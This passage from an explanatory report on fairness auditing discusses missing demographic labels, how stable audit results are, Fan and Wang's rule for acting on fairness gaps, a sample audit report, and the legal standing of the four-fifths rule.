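| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels |
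| 5. Availability | The share of labels on record and the number of people whose group is unknown |
| 6. Pattern of missing labels | Whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, beside the gaps by race and by sex |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy in the group the model serves worst, beside overall accuracy |
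| 9. Identity of the worst group | Which group that is, and how often the answer changes between reruns |

New York City's rules for hiring tools cover most of fields 5, 7 and 8. Tomar knows of no standard that includes fields 3, 4 or 9.

The case for the fields comes from Tomar's experiment on American census data. The four tasks were to predict whether people had recently moved, their income, their employment and their public health insurance. Tomar ran each task on 28 splits into training and test data, with five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) per split. In each of the 560 runs, the audit compared an ordinary model with four mitigations and recommended one. Tomar then hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels, either at random or mostly outside the largest group, and checked whether the recommendation changed.

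The audit's result changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were missing. But rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different seed changed the result in 53.8% of comparisons. An auditor who published only the first figure would blame missing labels for instability that occurs even with complete labels.

When every label was hidden, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, or 43.7% if candidates with identical predictions are counted once. The first figure is inflated because, without labels, two of the mitigations made exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the audit chose among the three by alphabetical order.

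The comparison with reruns is not quite fair because a new seed also changed which people the audit sampled. Tomar acknowledges that rerunning the audit on the same people would give a baseline below 53.8%, and that hiding labels might then look more disruptive than a rerun.

A more important limit is that the experiment hid labels only from training and mitigation. Tomar used all of them to measure the gaps and choose the recommendation, so the audit could always measure how each candidate treated each group. On the invented platform, the missing labels affect the measurement itself, so the experiment does not show that missing labels are harmless when an auditor wants to know the size of a gap.

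The last three fields cover harm that a smaller gap can hide. One mitigation sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it either widened a gap between combined groups or reduced accuracy in the worst-served combined group. Rerunning the ordinary model produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases. Overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst-served combined group both fell by 13.3 points on average, so the method narrowed gaps largely by making the model worse for everyone.

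Few auditors would accept such a loss. Only 1.7% of these cases kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's. Among them, the rate of hidden harm was 61.7%, which was not distinguishable from the 55.0% baseline. The worst-served group changed in 73.4% of the cases where that group's accuracy fell, but it also changed in 58.4% of ordinary reruns.

An institution with incomplete labels can't fill in field 4 as written, because it can't rerun its audit with complete ones. Field 4 is therefore an exception to Tomar's claim that the standard is easy to meet because it needs no demographic data that the institution lacks. The institution could rerun the audit on only the people who disclosed their labels, which would measure instability but not selection bias. Field 6 also needs an addition for voluntary labels, because an auditor could accurately describe each group's disclosure rate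 without revealing that disclosure depends on the decision within a group. On the invented platform, this dependence within group 2 causes the false gap.

### From a gap to a decision

Even a well-reported gap leaves the organisation to decide what to do about it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule that uses four numbers:

- the size of the observed gap
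- the probability that the true gap exceeds the smallest one worth acting on
- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of relevant people in the smaller group, such as those with a positive true outcome

The organisation decides how strong this evidence must be, based on factors such as the downsides of intervening, the harm from delay and whether it could reverse the change.

The rule then gives one of four recommendations. The organisation should mitigate the gap if the evidence is strong, precise and drawn from enough people. It should collect more data if the gap could be important but the evidence is too limited. It should monitor the model if there are weaker signs of a problem, and otherwise do nothing.

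Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones in simulations where they knew which gaps deserved action. The penalty in the last column is larger for a missed bias than for a false alarm.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Practical threshold alone | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
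| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| All the evidence combined | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The combined rule had about 90% fewer false alarms and 70% fewer missed biases than the rule based on the observed gap, but its cost was only 19% lower. Much of the remaining cost probably comes from waiting, because a rule that often recommends collecting more data avoids both errors without solving the problem. The fourth row is odd because a rule that always mitigates cannot miss a bias, so the error rates may not mean exactly what their names suggest.

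In four of five new simulated settings, including those with rare outcomes and unbalanced groups, a calibrated version of the rule had a loss at most 2% higher than a reference rule tuned to that setting. In the fifth, where real bias was very rare, its loss was 54.5% higher because it triggered action too late. For rare but serious harms, Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from elsewhere, deliberately sampling the affected group or acting as a precaution.

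Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Judging by the gap alone would have led to mitigation in 32 of them. The combined rule recommended mitigation in 8, and moved 20 of the others to collecting data and 4 to monitoring. Nobody knows how many of these changes were right, because the datasets don't record whether action was justified. Fan and Wang instead use stability under resampling as a reference, and warn that a stable recommendation may not be correct.

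That warning matters a great deal with voluntary labels. In the running example, the disclosers show a gap of 7.3 points, the interval is narrow and the smaller group has 13,200 labels. If the smallest gap worth acting on is 3 points, the calculated probability that the true gap exceeds it is almost 100%. An auditor relying on these four results would choose mitigation, although the true gap is zero. Resampling the same disclosers would give the same answer every time. The auditor therefore has to judge how well the disclosers represent their groups before applying the rule.

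### A sample report

The report below is for the running example. It assumes that the platform knows the size of group 2 from a reliable source and that, before seeing any results, the platform chose 3 points as the smallest gap worth acting on.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Selection rates of groups 1 and 2 among 1,000,000 users, of whom the model selected 200,000 |
| Disclosure rate by decision | 6.6% of selected users, 6.0% of the others |
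| Labels per group | Group 1: 48,000 (9,600 selected). Group 2: 13,200 (3,600 selected). Unknown: 938,800 |
| Raw gap | 20.0% and 27.3%, or 7.3 points in favour of group 2 |
| Gap weighted by decision | 18.5% and 25.4%, or 6.9 points in favour of group 2 |
| 95% interval, sampling error only | 6.1 to 7.7 points for the weighted gap |
| Check on the weights | They imply 214,500 members of group 2. The outside figure is 200,000 |
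| Tipping point | The gap is zero if selected members of group 2 disclose at 1.5 times the rate of its other members, and the decision makes no difference in group 1 |
| Range allowing for self-selection | 0 to 9.1 points if selected people in each group are at least as likely to disclose as the others. Without that assumption, from 23 points in favour of group 1 to 94 in favour of group 2 |
| Decision | Collect more data. Leave the model unchanged until a random follow-up of non-disclosers is complete |

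The three lines after the interval are the reason to wait before changing the model, although the interval alone would seem to justify a change. The weighted sample does not match the known size of group 2, so the model's decision alone does not explain who disclosed their labels, and a disclosure ratio of 1.5 in that group would remove the gap.

The number of answers the follow-up needs depends on the question. If all 2,000 non-disclosers in the follow-up described earlier answered, the margin of error would be about 3.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 6.9 points from no gap. Even if the true gap were zero, the platform would need about 5,300 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 3 points.

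The decision line should also include a deadline and the action that would follow each possible result, so that collecting more data doesn't postpone the decision indefinitely. For example, the platform could commit to mitigation if the new interval lies entirely beyond 3 points in either direction.

The report should include the same items for every group the auditor planned to examine, including groups with too few labels to support a conclusion and groups that a minimum response rate like the DWP's would exclude.

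### The costs of the two mistakes

A simple formula shows how much evidence an action needs. Let P be the probability that a harmful gap exists, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed harm. If acting would prevent the harm, it has the lower expected cost when

P > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the organisation should act once P, the probability that the harm is real, exceeds 20%. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. A false alarm does less damage when the response is cheap and reversible, so having an employee review borderline cases needs less evidence than rebuilding the model. The auditor can't take P from a significance test alone, because P must also reflect doubts about self-selection.

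False alarms can hurt users as well as waste money. Suppose the platform believed the false gap was real and retrained its model until it selected 20% of disclosers in each group. If people kept disclosing as before, group 2's true selection rate would fall from 20% to 14.3%. About 11,400 fewer of its members would appear on the recruiters' list, and the model, which had treated the groups equally, would now select group 2 at 0.71 times the rate of group 1.

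A missed harm can be just as large. In the earlier example of a hidden gap, the model selected 20% of group 1 and 15% of group 2, but the selection rates among disclosers were equal. Group 2 would have 10,000 fewer places than at an equal rate, and this shortfall would last as long as the platform used the model. The organisation bears little of that harm directly, which is a good reason to involve the affected users or a regulator in setting M.

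### Why four-fifths does not settle the matter

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for these consequences. It also uses the measured rates without correcting them, so the false gap in the running example would count as evidence of adverse impact on group 1.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Selection rates of 20% and 16% have a ratio of 0.80, right at the threshold, but the same model's rejection rates, 80% and 84%, have a ratio of 0.95.

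The rule comes from guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it was never meant to be automatic. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a smaller difference may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made a group's applicants atypical. The guidelines let employers with many applicants keep records on only a sample, provided it is "appropriate in terms of the applicant population and adequate in size". A voluntary sample may be large enough but still not appropriate for the applicant population.

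The rule's legal standing is now in doubt too. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. It accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. It also argues that employers themselves discriminate when they change a neutral practice to alter the racial balance, so acting on a false gap could carry more legal risk.

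The DOJ opinion does not amend the statute or end claims by private individuals or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review reports that this would not change how other agencies apply them. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

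Under the guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with the smaller adverse impact when two are about equally valid. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a person who sues must show that an equally effective alternative would have had less impact. An auditor who confirms a gap should therefore test whether another version of the model would work as well with a smaller gap, and report the result.
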